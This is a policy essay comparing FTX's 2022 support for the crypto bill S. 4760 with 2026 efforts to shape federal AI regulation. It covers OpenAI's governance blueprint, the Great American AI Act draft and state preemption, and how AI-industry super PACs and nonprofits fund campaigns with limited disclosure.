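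CoinDesk reported that DeFi supporters called the bill a de facto ban that would entrench centralised exchanges, and that many of them saw it as Bankman-Fried's way of getting rid of competitors. The wording alone does not prove that motive, because the drafters may have copied the phrase "centralized market" from the Commodity Exchange Act, which uses it in its duties for futures exchanges. An incumbent can benefit from such a clause without having written it, and then has no reason to ask for a correction.

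The complaints had some effect. In October 2022 Gabriel Shapiro, the top lawyer at the crypto firm Delphi Labs, published a leaked redraft with a limited exemption for anyone who "develops or publishes software". He thought the exemption could help DeFi, while other critics still expected a ban. Leaving DeFi out altogether would also have had a drawback, because hackers regularly steal from its users.

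### Would the bill have stopped the collapse?

At the Senate Agriculture Committee hearing in December 2022, Stabenow asked Behnam whether the bill would have prohibited the conduct that brought FTX down, and he said it would. He was right about the text, because mixing customers' money with the firm's would have broken several of the bill's clauses. But fraud was already illegal and Bankman-Fried committed it anyway, so it matters more whether the CFTC would have caught him in time.

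Behnam's best evidence was LedgerX, the CFTC-registered company that FTX had bought. CFTC staff checked its customers' assets every day directly with the outside custodians, without relying on LedgerX. He argued that with the same daily view of FTX US, they could have stopped much of what happened. This is a good argument for registration, although the bill did not require daily checks. It gave the CFTC power to inspect platforms and left the methods to the agency.

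The argument is much weaker for FTX.com, the main exchange, which operated from the Bahamas. Boozman had asked Behnam what the CFTC could have done if FTX.com had been a registered American exchange, which it was not. According to a chart that FTX's new management had released the day before, only about 2 per cent of FTX.com's customers' exposure was in the United States. Behnam suspected that some Americans had got round the exchange's block with software that hides a user's location.

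S. 4760 applied to foreign activity that had a foreseeable and significant effect in the United States, or that involved taking orders from Americans. The 2 per cent of FTX.com's customers who were American might have been enough to bring the exchange under the bill. The CFTC could then have sued FTX.com for operating without registration, as it had sued the offshore derivatives exchange BitMEX in 2020. But FTX.com could have responded by blocking Americans properly, and the rest of its customers would have been no safer. Behnam expected clear rules to persuade some exchanges to move to the United States and register, but an exchange that was secretly spending its customers' money had a strong reason to stay away.

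The bill would also have come too late to prevent FTX's collapse, because it would have had no effect until the CFTC finished its registration rule, which Behnam expected to take 12 to 18 months. Even if Congress had passed S. 4760 on the day Stabenow introduced it, exchanges would have started registering in August 2023 at the earliest, nine months after FTX's bankruptcy. The bill might prevent a similar collapse at an exchange in the United States. Industry groups now make a similar claim for a later bill, as in the Crypto Council for Innovation's *How Clarity Act Would Have Protected Americans from FTX* (2026), and that claim needs the same checks on location and timing.

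### Why FTX backed it

Senator Michael Bennet asked why FTX would support a bill it could not have complied with. Several explanations fit the public record, and more than one may be true.

The bill threatened FTX less than its text suggests. FTX US would have had to register, but most of the customers and most of the missing money were at FTX.com, which could have stayed offshore. Bankman-Fried may also have expected to repay the money before any rule took effect, or expected Congress not to act. The bill would also have helped FTX US's business by giving it a single federal regulator and letting it avoid state licensing, while imposing duties on decentralised competitors that they could hardly meet.

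Supporting regulation was also good for FTX's reputation with customers and investors. A few days after the bankruptcy, Bankman-Fried told Vox reporter Kelsey Piper that his public talk about wanting good regulation had been "just PR". He later said he had been venting and had not expected her to publish the messages, so they are weaker evidence than they look. He may even have thought the bill was good policy and his own conduct a temporary exception.

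I think reputation and the offshore loophole are the most likely reasons, because together they meant that supporting the bill had almost no downside for him. No one outside FTX could have known his motives in August 2022, but lawmakers didn't need to. They could have asked him which of his companies would have to register, and whether each of them already met the customer-property rules. An honest answer would have exposed the shortfall, and lying could itself have been a crime.

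The full Senate never voted on S. 4760. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act* records that the bill lapsed when the old Congress ended on 3 January 2023.

### OpenAI's blueprint and the duties it already meets

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to relieve AI companies of the growing number of state bills in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. By June 2026 it was praising some state laws. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes a national framework that draws on the "emerging consensus" in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It also calls for a stronger CAISI and a wider plan to prepare the government for AI risks.

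All three state laws require large developers to report serious incidents and publish safety frameworks, which explain how a company tests for and reduces catastrophic risks. If other states copied these laws, as OpenAI's "reverse federalism" strategy intends, little would change for OpenAI, because a company can use much the same framework everywhere. Illinois also requires independent audits, so a national audit requirement would mostly repeat a duty that OpenAI will have anyway. The main new requirement is mandatory testing by CAISI.

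The duties that OpenAI's plan would cancel are harder to identify. The company's announcement does not name a state law it wants removed. But a state that left technical reviews to federal experts, as OpenAI wants, would give up any plan to test models itself or delay a dangerous one. The plan would probably spare OpenAI mainly from laws that states might otherwise have passed, and no one can list those. If the plan became a federal statute with a preemption clause, that clause would need its own row in the comparison.

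FTX was secretly breaking the duties it backed, while OpenAI already meets most of the ones it supports. That makes OpenAI's support easier to believe, but it means the company is giving up less than it appears to from its list of proposals. A legislator could ask OpenAI which parts of the plan would require it to do something new.

### The Great American AI Act

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. They wanted comments before formally introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft's 45 sections range from school lessons about AI to international standards. Only a few bind frontier developers, and in exchange the draft would ban certain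 state laws for three years.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, examined those sections for the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI). He called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety that anyone had yet proposed, but argued that it would do more harm than good as written. His analysis makes it possible to fill in the table:

| Duty | State law in mid-2026 | The June draft | Net change |
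|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Required in three states, with little control over quality | Nearly the same duty; the Commerce Department may set minimum standards | A gain |
| Incident reports | Required in the same three states | A similar federal duty | About the same |
| Independent audits | Illinois only, under general standards | CAISI licenses auditors and writes detailed rules | A gain, with a gap in enforcement |
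| Whistleblower protection | Protects reports of lawbreaking, in California among other states | Protects reports of violations of federal law | Almost none |
| Other state laws on developing AI | Several, including rules on child safety and training data | No effect for three years | A loss |

The draft's gains over state law come mostly from rule-making. California's law lets a company comply with a vague document. Bullock cites Elon Musk's company xAI, which published a much thinner framework than its competitors. The draft would let the Commerce Department set rules on the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of such documents. Illinois's audits have a similar weakness, because each company will choose and pay its own auditor and the law gives the state no explicit power to write detailed standards. Auditors may therefore compete by being lenient. Under the draft, CAISI could set rules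 on conflicts of interest and revoke a bad auditor's licence.

Bullock found that the draft gave CAISI no clear power to make a developer act on an auditor's findings. CAISI could penalise a company for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but a company that hired an auditor and provided its records might face no penalty for ignoring the auditor's recommendations.

The draft's whistleblower section protected only employees who reported a violation of federal law. An FTX employee who had gone to the authorities would have been reporting a crime, but an AI researcher who thinks a model is dangerous may have no violation to report, because building the model can be legal. A separate bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would also protect those who warn the government of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. Trahan's office told Bullock's side of the debate that it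 was open to fixing both this gap and the audit problem.

### How much the draft would cancel

The draft would have cancelled any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Some readers thought this clause covered only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock would have accepted losing those laws, since the draft replaced them with stronger versions of the same duties, but he doubted that a court would read the clause so narrowly.

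The definition of development is part of the problem, as it included training a model, fine-tuning it and testing it before release. Courts also tend to look at what a state law does in practice, whatever its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court considered a federal law that barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses. California had banned the sale of meat from certain pigs, and the court held that the ban was in effect an order to slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a state rule for companies that offer chatbots could fail if the only way to comply is to train the model differently.

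Bullock therefore expected the draft to cancel a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, a California law on disclosing training data, and Colorado's rules on automated decisions. Child-safety laws for chatbots, such as Idaho's, might or might not have survived. He was most worried about laws that do not exist yet, because states would lose three years in which to respond to new risks and Congress might not update the federal rules.

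This last argument depends on a forecast that states will keep passing stronger laws. They often have, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that they were legislating more, despite the president's warning not to. But states can also weaken their laws, as Colorado did when it replaced its AI law in May 2026. The objection to cancelling existing child-safety rules without replacing them doesn't depend on a forecast, and it is the stronger of the two.

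Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found opposition to the draft from industry, civil society and labour groups. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. FTX's bill had a single prominent corporate champion, whereas companies disagreed with one another and with the drafters over the AI draft, so it does not fit a simple story of an industry writing its own law.

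### One national standard

Companies sell the same AI model in every state, so a strict rule in one large state can in effect bind the whole country, including people who had no vote on it. Andreessen Horowitz is also right that differing state rules are hardest on start-ups. The federal government has better access to classified information, more technical staff and more experience writing complex rules than any state.

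Bullock opposed the draft's preemption clause but made a strong case for federal action. If AI creates serious national security risks within the next few years, only the federal government can manage them, and it cannot build the expertise in a few weeks. When the administration restricted Anthropic's models in June, it had to improvise with export controls, which Congress had designed for other purposes, and the company had no established way to contest the decision.

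Congress could, however, set up CAISI, the audits and the reporting duties without preempting state law, so the case for preemption depends on the burden of complying with both. For frontier safety, that burden is still small. According to Bullock, the three state laws are almost identical on transparency, and parts of the federal draft copy California's nearly word for word. The burden could grow if state laws diverge, but that would justify preemption only as protection against laws that have not yet been written.

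The effect of a federal law also depends on the administration that enforces it. Bullock noted that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns, and his department would have written the rules. State attorneys general can enforce state laws if federal officials lose interest in enforcing theirs. Under S. 4760, the CFTC would have been the only regulator overseeing a registered exchange, though states could still have brought fraud cases.

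I think the case for federal duties is much better than the case for broad preemption, and the two don't have to be in the same bill. Bills combine them because the companies and many Republicans want preemption, and Democrats can demand safety rules in return. A fair version of that bargain would preempt only the state duties that the federal law replaces.

### The preemption fight, from 2025 to December 2026

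The first attempt to preempt state AI laws offered the states nothing in return. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most of these laws, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. In November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were again looking for a way to pass similar language. Congress left such language out of that year's defence bill.

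President Trump then acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes what followed. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted.

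An executive order cannot repeal a state law. EPIC, a privacy group, has argued this at every stage, and says the trade commission can't repeal one either. But pressure can change a state law without a court ruling. Both xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and before any judge ruled, the state replaced it with one based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the change removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the main cause, because businesses in Colorado had been lobbying against the law since it passed.

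Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. State rules that protect minors, govern the companies that deploy AI or apply to businesses generally would survive. This is close to the one-for-one trade that Bullock wanted. Legislators should check whether "new" means laws passed after the federal one or any duty that goes beyond it, because that could determine whether existing state laws survive.

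On 19 November 2026 Trahan published a summary that goes further and calls for "floor preemption", in which federal law would set a minimum, override weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place. Democrats take control of the House in January, so the rewritten version may become the leading one there. As of early December, Congress has passed no law that preempts state AI rules.

A floor would protect the public better than the June draft, but it would not give companies the single standard they have asked for, because any state could still pass stricter rules. Their response to the rewritten bill will therefore show more about what they want than their support for a "federal framework" did. Congress would have to decide who judges whether a state law is more protective. A law with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents clearly is, but it is much harder to say whether a state audit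 that covers fewer risks in more depth is stronger than the federal one. If a federal agency decides, companies will lobby it, and if the courts decide, the answer could take years.

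## Who pays for the campaign, and how much of that the public can see

Companies that want Congress to pass a bill can also spend money to help elect the people who vote on it. Much of this spending appears in public reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that oversees campaign finance. But a report identifies only the person or organisation that made the payment, so before November 2022 nothing in the reports showed that two FTX executives were straw donors, meaning they gave someone else's money in their own names.

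### What the reports listed before FTX collapsed

Bankman-Fried gave openly to Democrats. He spent about $5.2 million to help elect Joe Biden in 2020, and Roll Call put his reported contributions for 2021 and 2022 at $39.9 million. About $27 million of that went to Protect Our Future, a super PAC that backed candidates who promised to prepare for pandemics. Ryan Salame, who ran FTX's Bahamian subsidiary, gave more than $24 million before the 2022 midterms, mostly to Republicans, according to West Hawaii Today's *Top FTX executive sentenced to 7 1/2 years in prison* (2024). Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, gave mainly to Democratic causes. He gave $1.1 million to a fund that supports LGBTQ candidates, according to Fortune (2023).

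The reports also give each donor's employer. Sorting them by employer in the autumn of 2022 would have shown that two FTX executives had given roughly $64 million between them, one mostly to Democrats and the other mostly to Republicans. That was a good reason to ask what FTX wanted from both parties, but it was not evidence of a crime. On paper, Salame could afford his donations, because his FTX holdings were at one point worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *The Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2024).

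### Whose money it was

Prosecutors described the scheme in that memorandum, which they wrote for Salame's sentencing. Alameda wired money to a bank account in Salame's or Singh's name and recorded the transfer as a loan or an expense. Most of these "loans" had no written agreement, and prosecutors found no interest, collateral or repayment. Salame or Singh then donated to a campaign or committee, which named him in its FEC report without knowing that the information was false.

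Prosecutors counted more than 300 unlawful contributions of this kind, worth tens of millions of dollars. They put the three men's total political giving at more than $100 million.

An American company may give unlimited sums to a super PAC under its own name, so FTX could have spent heavily without straw donors. But companies may not give to federal candidates, and in 2022 an individual could give a candidate only $2,900 per election. The straw donors let Bankman-Fried get around that limit dozens of times. They also hid his support for Republicans from Democrats. Salame told a confidant that neither party would speak to someone who gave to the other. A political consultant told Singh he would be the "center left face of our spending", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sam Bankman-Fried prosecutors allege plot to shape crypto policy* (2023).

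Prosecutors have given different accounts of how much of this money came from customers. In a later indictment, covered in Blockworks' *New indictment alleges Sam Bankman-Fried gave more than $100M to politicians*, they alleged that the whole sum was stolen from customers. They said only that at least some of Alameda's money was in the sentencing memorandum. Prosecutors also accepted that Salame had not known about the theft at the time.

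Salame pleaded guilty in September 2023 to the campaign-finance conspiracy and to running an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Prosecutors asked for five to seven years in prison, and the judge gave him seven and a half. The U.S. Department of Justice also listed more than $6 million in forfeiture and more than $5 million in restitution. Singh pleaded guilty too and cooperated with prosecutors.

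No jury ruled on a campaign-finance charge against Bankman-Fried himself. Fortune (2024) attributed this to complications with his extradition from the Bahamas. Prosecutors dropped plans for a second trial in December 2023.

Salame also paid for the congressional campaign of his partner, the former crypto lobbyist Michelle Bond, by a simpler method. He had already given the legal maximum, so he wired hundreds of thousands of dollars to her personal account, and she passed the money to the campaign. More than $200,000 of it arrived after she had lost the primary. In August 2024 prosecutors charged Bond with illegally financing her campaign this way, as Fortune (2024) reported.

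### Gifts that no election report covers

Bankman-Fried also supported organisations that do not have to report their donors to the FEC. His brother Gabriel ran Guarding Against Pandemics, a nonprofit that lobbied Congress. The FTX Future Fund, the company's philanthropic arm, gave a grant to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. In November 2022 Bankman-Fried told an interviewer, Tiffany Fong, that he had given about as much to Republicans as to Democrats and had kept the Republican gifts "dark". His word is weak evidence for the amount, but he could have hidden gifts by making them through organisations of this kind.

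News organisations also took his money. Semafor accepted an investment, and ProPublica, The Intercept and Vox accepted grants from his family's foundation. Some recipients announced the money themselves, and a grant does not prove that coverage was slanted. Vox published the messages in which he dismissed his own talk of regulation. The Block, a crypto news site, was a worse case because its chief executive had not told his newsroom that Alameda had lent him $43 million. He resigned in December 2022 after the loans became public.

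### What the law makes public, and when

A super PAC must name everyone who gives it more than $200 in a year and list its larger payments, with the recipient and purpose of each. In an election year it can report monthly, usually by the 20th, or quarterly, by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 31 January, with extra reports shortly before and after elections. The report before a general election is due 12 days before the vote and covers money received up to 20 days before it. The next report is due 30 days after the vote, so voters cannot learn who gave in the last three weeks until the election is over.

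Spending on ads becomes public much sooner. A group that spends $10,000 or more for or against a candidate must file a notice within 48 hours. In the last 20 days before an election, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. A typical notice, such as one that Lead Left PAC (2026) filed in May, lists the contractor, the amount and the candidate, but not the super PAC's donors.

A social welfare nonprofit, or 501(c)(4), may campaign for candidates as long as this is not its primary activity. Lawyers usually take that to mean less than half of its spending, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. The nonprofit generally does not have to name its donors publicly. If it gives $10 million to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit as the donor, and the original givers stay private unless someone can prove they gave the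 money for that purpose.

There is a serious argument for donor privacy. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP to hand over its membership list, because exposed members had faced reprisals. The argument is much weaker for a company that gives $20 million to influence its own regulation. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) recommends stronger disclosure rules and, ultimately, an end to unlimited election spending by companies and billionaires. Congress could protect ordinary members' privacy by requiring nonprofits to name only their largest donors when they fund election spending.

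### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC that opposes stricter AI regulation and wants one federal framework to override state rules. It passes most of its money to Think Big, a super PAC that supports Democrats, and American Mission, one that supports Republicans. By early November, Leading the Future had paid out roughly $52 million, including $20 million to each of the two, according to Koltai (2026), *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*.

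Four people provided about 93 per cent of the money. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of Molly White's election tracker, lists $80.8 million in receipts across the network. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000.

The group's public claims have been much larger than its reported receipts:

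| Date | What the group said it had raised or would spend | Receipts in its FEC reports |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, at launch | $100 million | None due yet |
| End of 2025 | $125 million | $50.3 million |
| Spring 2026 | More than $140 million | $75.5 million by 31 March |

The launch figure comes from Fortune (2025) and the last claim from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Part of the gap exists because Brockman and his wife did not give another $25 million in early 2026, as the group had said they would. Brockman told OpenAI staff in June that he had no plans to give more (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*), and the public learned this on 30 September. But Leading the Future's (2026) first-quarter report had already shown in April that the money had not arrived. Some of the rest may have gone to the group's nonprofit, Build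 American AI, which does not name its donors. The super PAC gave the nonprofit $5 million in 2025, according to NOTUS.

Koltai attributes a $125 million total to FEC filings, but it matches Leading the Future's own claim, and the itemised donations add up to far less. The group's payments of $52 million and the $34 million that its whole network still held in October would account for about $86 million at most.

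The public can see less about where the money went. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). If such a company pays the contractors, the FEC report lists the company but not the contractors. A watchdog says this breaks the disclosure rules. Bloomberg (2026) reported in May that the super PACs denied wrongdoing in response to a complaint about their payments.

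OpenAI says that Brockman gave in a personal capacity and that it neither directs the group nor can see into its operations. It published that statement after staff pressed Chris Lehane about the connection at a tense meeting in May, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven employees later gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, an opposing super PAC. Calling the Brockmans' $25 million a company donation would be unfair, but a legislator can reasonably ask OpenAI whether it wants the same bill as its president's political allies.

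### Public First and Anthropic's restricted gifts

The rival network supports stronger AI safety rules and reveals less about its donors. Its parent, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) with three super PACs under it: Public First, Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats), and Defending Our Values (for Republicans). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helps lead the network, also co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation.

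Public First Action gave the three super PACs about $24.3 million, according to Koltai's figures. Citation Needed's *Public First* puts donations from named individuals at a little over $4 million. Anthropic staff gave about $3.2 million of that, including $1 million from Dario Amodei, the chief executive. So most of this network's election money came through an organisation that does not have to disclose its donors.

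Anthropic (2026) said in July that it had given Public First Action $40 million in two gifts, and that neither could be used to influence elections. It made the first gift in February, and for two months neither side disclosed the restriction, while major newspapers reported that Anthropic was funding election ads. Transformer learned of the restriction only after asking whether the gift complied with the law that bars federal contractors from making political contributions. The misunderstanding helped Public First Action, because politicians thought it had more money for elections than it did.

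This kind of restriction also does less than it appears to. If Anthropic pays for staff, research and issue ads, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. The nonprofit can also run ads that praise a member of Congress for supporting AI safeguards but don't ask anyone to vote, and those ads may not count as political activity for tax purposes.

Public First Action said on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million by then, so if the claim is accurate, more than $60 million came from other donors, most of whom the public cannot identify. Supporters of stricter AI rules should find this as troubling as Build American AI's secrecy. Legislators who want to know who funds the safety side have to rely on what the donors choose to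 reveal.

### Meta and the groups outside federal reports

Meta has concentrated on state politics and paid for its own committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project and a separate committee for California. Early in 2026, press reports put its planned spending at about $65 million. But *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online count of disclosed spending, attributed only $1.9 million to Meta by 22 June. Some of the money was probably still unspent, and committees in state races often report to state agencies under different rules. FEC records alone will therefore make Meta look much less active than it is.

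Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit aligned with the Trump White House, has pledged another $100 million, according to The Nation. Making a pledge does not require the group to report anything.

These gaps explain why published totals for the industry differ. In June, Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* listed more than $237 million raised by 17 committees, while Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million from AI donors by September. To interpret such a figure, a reader needs to know whether it includes nonprofits, pledges and money left over from earlier elections.

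### People who worked on both campaigns

The AI networks borrowed their structure from Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, which also has one affiliate for each party. FTX also split its giving between the parties, with Singh as the public donor to one side and Salame to the other. Unlike with FTX, anyone can look up Leading the Future and see that the same people pay for Think Big and American Mission.

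Fairshake and Leading the Future also share some staff. Josh Vlasto, a former aide to Senator Chuck Schumer, worked for Fairshake and now helps to lead Leading the Future. His co-leader, Zac Moffatt, founded the Republican consultancy Targeted Victory, where Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, used to work. Targeted Victory is a weaker link to crypto, since consultancies serve many industries. Andreessen Horowitz is a stronger one, because the firm was one of Fairshake's largest donors and its founders are now the largest donors to Leading the Future.

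Chris Lehane has the closest ties to both industries. He was chief strategy officer of the crypto investor Haun Ventures from March 2022 until he joined OpenAI in April 2024, and he joined Coinbase's board that July, according to Fintool's *Chris Lehane*. By July 2026 he was OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). Emilie Choi, Coinbase's chief operating officer, told Transformer that he "helped us flip DC on its head" (*The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*). He has directed OpenAI's lobbying while serving on the board of a crypto exchange that lobbies the same Congress. This is legal and public, but lawmakers who meet him should know which company he represents.

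No evidence links any AI donor to stolen funds. FTX bought its stake in Anthropic partly with customers' money, but the bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024, two years before Anthropic's first gift to Public First Action. The AI industry's campaign resembles FTX's in that a few people or companies provide most of the money and the public can see only part of it. Crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million on the 2026 midterms, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

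### What a reader can check, and on which dates

| Check | Where to look | When |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid for an ad, and which contractor received the money | FEC spending notices | Within 24 or 48 hours |
| How much one company's staff gave in total | Super PAC reports, sorted by employer | Each quarter, or each month for some groups |
| Whether a group has the money it claims | Receipts in the same reports | The same dates |
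| Who gave in the last weeks before an election | The post-election report | 30 days after the vote (3 December in 2026) |
| What a company spent on lobbying, and on which bills | Lobbying reports to Congress | 20 January, April, July and October |
| Which groups a nonprofit funded | Its tax return, Form 990 | The following May, or November with an extension |

A committee that starts late can delay the most important of these checks. Building the Future, a new arm of the Leading the Future network, began running ads in mid-October. On 1 December, Transformer's *Building the Future* listed $2.51 million in spending and no receipts, because the available financial totals ended on 30 September. The post-election report was due on 3 December.

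In 2027, a year without a general election, super PACs that report quarterly can switch to two reports a year, due on 31 July and 31 January. If a donor gives in January, when the new Congress takes up preemption, the public may not find out until the end of July. Lobbying reports will still appear every quarter, so they will be the earliest regular record of what the companies are doing.

A committee does not have to wait for a filing to ask a witness who funds the groups that support the witness's position, whether any of the money came with conditions, and whether someone else reimbursed the donors. If a committee had asked Salame the last question in 2022, the truthful answer would have been that Alameda had supplied the money.

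## What the election spending achieved

Crypto companies returned to election spending soon after FTX fell, this time in their own names. In 2023 they set up Fairshake, a super PAC whose main backers are Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz. The LPE Project's *The Results of the Crypto Bro Elections* says the industry had apparently hired better campaign finance lawyers.

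### How Fairshake worked in 2024

*A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that crypto super PACs spent $132.9 million on races for 67 House and Senate seats in 2024. Nearly all of it came from Fairshake and its two affiliates, Protect Progress, which backed Democrats, and Defend American Jobs, which backed Republicans.

The largest sums went to a few Senate races. Defend American Jobs spent $40.1 million to help the Republican Bernie Moreno beat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democratic chair of the Banking Committee and a well-known critic of crypto. *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* (Mueller, 2025) reports that Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, although she had taken no real position on the industry. Fairshake also spent about $10 million each to elect two Democrats, Ruben Gallego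 in Arizona and Elissa Slotkin in Michigan. Politicians from either party could therefore expect help for supporting the industry, or heavy spending against them for criticising it.

Fairshake gave smaller sums to candidates who were going to win anyway. The payments gave it grateful allies and a good record, and it later said that it had won 91 per cent of its races.

Fairshake's ads rarely mentioned crypto. In a 2025 thread that the user Algon reposted on the forum LessWrong, the AI policy researcher Daniel Eth explained that few voters choose a candidate based on crypto policy, so an ad about it would waste money. Fairshake instead paid for ads on subjects such as immigration, inflation and healthcare, which could hurt or help a candidate far more. Voters had little reason to connect these ads with a dispute over token regulation, but the candidate's colleagues in Congress knew who had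 paid for them and why.

Fairshake may owe some of its reputation to wins that another group helped secure. Mueller found that the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobby, or its staff had also spent money in 61 of the 65 races Fairshake entered. Two people who knew of Fairshake's internal discussions told her that it often followed AIPAC, and one thought Fairshake wanted headlines from near-certain wins. Fairshake called this "all BS". AIPAC endorsed 361 candidates that year, so a large overlap was likely anyway. It also spent nothing against Brown or Porter.

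The defeats of Brown and Porter made Fairshake well known, but the evidence that it caused them is mixed. Senator Tim Scott, who now chairs the Banking Committee, said that the industry "literally" put Moreno in the Senate. Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Donald Trump carried by eleven, and Fairshake's $40 million could have decided a race that close. Porter finished third in her primary, about 16 points short of a place in the general election, and $10 million is unlikely to account for all of that gap.

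### What the industry got from Washington

The SEC dropped its lawsuits against Coinbase in February 2025, the exchange Kraken in March and Binance, the world's largest exchange, in May. In August it ended its court fight with Ripple, which still had to pay a $125 million penalty. The commission said it dropped the Coinbase case to help it rework its crypto policy, and that it had made no judgment on the merits.

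Congress did not vote on any of this. The president chooses the SEC's chairman, and Gary Gensler left that post on the day Trump took office. Fairshake had stayed out of the presidential race, so its ads can't explain the dropped cases. But other crypto money may help to explain Trump's support for the industry. *Move Fast and Break Everything* (Ferguson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how crypto companies and billionaires allied themselves with Trump early in the 2024 campaign and turned him from a sceptic into a champion of crypto. His family then went into the crypto business, and his financial disclosure showed about $1.2 billion in income from crypto in one year.

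The industry's main success in Congress was the GENIUS Act, which Trump signed on 18 July 2025. It covers stablecoins, tokens whose issuers promise to redeem them for a dollar each. Issuers must hold enough cash and short-term assets to keep that promise, and may not pay interest. Banks feared that savers would move deposits into stablecoins, and the interest ban was a major reason they did not fight the bill harder. Ferguson and colleagues write that the ban had already broken down by January 2026, because one large issuer was advertising 10 per cent returns through legally separate affiliates.

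The CLARITY Act is a much larger bill and succeeds the one FTX backed in 2022. It would divide authority over other tokens between the SEC and the CFTC, with the CFTC overseeing the spot market. The House passed it in July 2025 with 78 Democratic votes, and the Senate Banking Committee approved its version in May 2026. On 15 September it needed 60 votes to advance in the full Senate but got 49, with 50 against, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). All the Democrats and four Republicans voted no.

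One of the four, Thom Tillis, supported the bill and switched sides only so that Republican leaders could call another vote, according to The Contrarian's *CLARITY Act Fails in the Senate* (2026). The other three said the bill might reduce lending by community banks. Among Democrats the main obstacle was Trump's crypto income, and new ethics language that the White House offered before the vote did not persuade them.

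*Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu, 2026) reported on 14 November that Senator Cynthia Lummis was still pressing for the bill, which she said closed a loophole Democrats had complained about. The bill lapses if the Senate does not pass it before the new Congress meets on 3 January, and its supporters would then have to start again with Democrats in control of both chambers.

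### How much the money explains

Ferguson and colleagues tested whether crypto money was associated with how 212 House Democrats voted on the GENIUS and CLARITY Acts in July 2025. They counted donations to each member and ads for or against them since the 2022 election cycle, and controlled for ideology and the district's shares of rich and Hispanic households. Each extra $1,000 was associated with a rise of about 0.2 per cent in the odds of voting for the GENIUS Act. The rise was 0.1 per cent for the CLARITY Act, at the edge of statistical significance.

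On these estimates, $10,000 would raise a member's chance of voting yes on GENIUS from 50 to 50.5 per cent, and $100,000 would raise it to about 55 per cent. More than half of House Democrats had received less than $10,000, and four in five had received less than $100,000. The money therefore made almost no difference to most members' votes, though it could have been one of several influences on a few dozen. Ideology was a stronger predictor, and conservative Democrats were much more likely to vote yes.

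The money may not have caused even this small effect. Donors prefer politicians who already agree with them, and a score for general ideology does not measure a member's earlier views on crypto. The totals also run to the end of July, so they include some money that arrived after the vote. But the method could also miss some influence, because a member who received nothing and voted yes out of fear of a $10 million attack would count as evidence that money had no effect.

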